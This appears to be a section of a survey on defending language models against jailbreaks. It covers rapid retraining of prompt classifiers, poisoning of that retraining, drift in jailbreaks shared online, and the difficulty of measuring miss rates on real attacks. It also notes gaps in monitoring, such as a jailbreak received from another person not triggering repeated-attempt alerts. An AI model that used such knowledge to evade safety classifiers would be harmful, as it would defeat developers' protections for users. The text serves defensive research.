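### Retraining on new attacks

A classifier may not have to withstand every attack if its developer can repair it quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six jailbreak strategies. They gave the defender one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, each applying the same technique to a different harmful request. They retrained a prompt classifier on these imitations and harmless conversations from WildChat.

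Retraining cut the success rate of attacks that used the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks that used unseen variants of those strategies by a factor of more than 15. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless conversations. Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. When the researchers only repeated the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when the training included all the imitations.

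Synthetic data is most useful when it imitates successful attacks, but this method differs from style randomization. Each set of imitations starts from an attack that worked, keeps its structure and varies its content. Starting from a real success makes the method similar to the one in robotics that simulates many variations of a robot's own failures.

The researchers had still chosen the unseen variants in advance, and nobody searched the retrained classifier for new weaknesses. Peng and colleagues note that attackers who know about the retraining could design attacks around it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) shows that attackers can also corrupt the retraining, making the classifier flag harmless messages or miss attacks.

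*JailbreaksOverTime* covers a longer period, following jailbreaks that people shared online during 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this fixed detector caught 95.8% of attacks, while one retrained every week caught 99.7%. The retrained detector did equally well whether people labelled the new examples or it labelled them itself.

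Self-labelling works here because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so last week's detector could recognize most of this week's attacks. The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks were sampled from only 76 templates, according to their popularity on a website. This drift is more like a machine wearing out than an opponent looking for weaknesses. The researchers expect self-labelling to fail against a completely new technique and propose a separate monitor for such cases.

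Speed determines how much protection retraining gives. If attackers find $\lambda$ new jailbreaks per month, and each works for $T$ months before the developer finds and blocks it, then on average

$$\lambda T$$

jailbreaks are usable at any time. With one new jailbreak a month and a three-day repair, the average is 0.1. That may be acceptable if each success does little harm. Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious damage.

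Most of $T$ may be the time it takes to notice the attack, since a jailbreak that the classifier misses triggers no alert. The search for a jailbreak is easier to notice. Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged during the public demonstration, but it points out that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off. Paid attackers made 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk vulnerability in the 2026 system, and that many attempts would be hard to overlook. Someone who receives a finished jailbreak from another person doesn't need to make repeated attempts, so watching for them would not reveal the attack.

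### The shortage of labelled real attacks

The results so far come from red-team attempts and machine-composed attacks. Red-teamers do respond to the classifier, but they work for a reward, on questions that someone else chose and under rules that a criminal wouldn't follow. Machine-composed attacks, such as the 5,681 held-out attempts on the chemical-weapons classifiers, are easy to produce in large numbers but contain only the techniques that researchers built into them. Kramár and colleagues took their plain attacks from a set that security experts had curated, and generated the multi-turn, long and rewritten ones. They don't describe any of these sets as coming from deployment.

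Attacks found in deployment would be the most direct evidence, but very few have labels. *JailbreaksOverTime* reports a search for general-purpose jailbreaks in roughly 19,700 WildChat prompts. The researchers ran every prompt through a language model, used an automatic tool to flag harmful replies, and read the 1,200 prompts that had produced them, finding 54 jailbreaks. The true number could be higher, because this search misses any attack whose reply the tool didn't flag.

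Collections from internet forums are larger, but they contain the prompts people share, which may differ from the prompts people use. The same researchers examined 2,674 distinct prompts that an existing dataset labelled as jailbreaks. They accepted 938 as general-purpose jailbreaks, and only 72 of those included a harmful request. They added requests from other datasets to the rest.

A developer can't measure a miss rate precisely with 54 real attacks. If a classifier missed three of them, its measured miss rate would be 5.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Even a classifier that caught all 54 could miss 5% of such attacks.

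Companies have far more conversations, but privacy restricts what they can share, and the attacks they know about are mostly ones that some detector caught, so a miss rate calculated from those attacks would be too low. Labeling a random sample of traffic would avoid this bias, but it takes a lot of reading. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier misses 5% of attacks, reviewers would have to read about 20 million conversations to find 100 missed ones. None of the classifier studies described here reports a miss rate measured this way.
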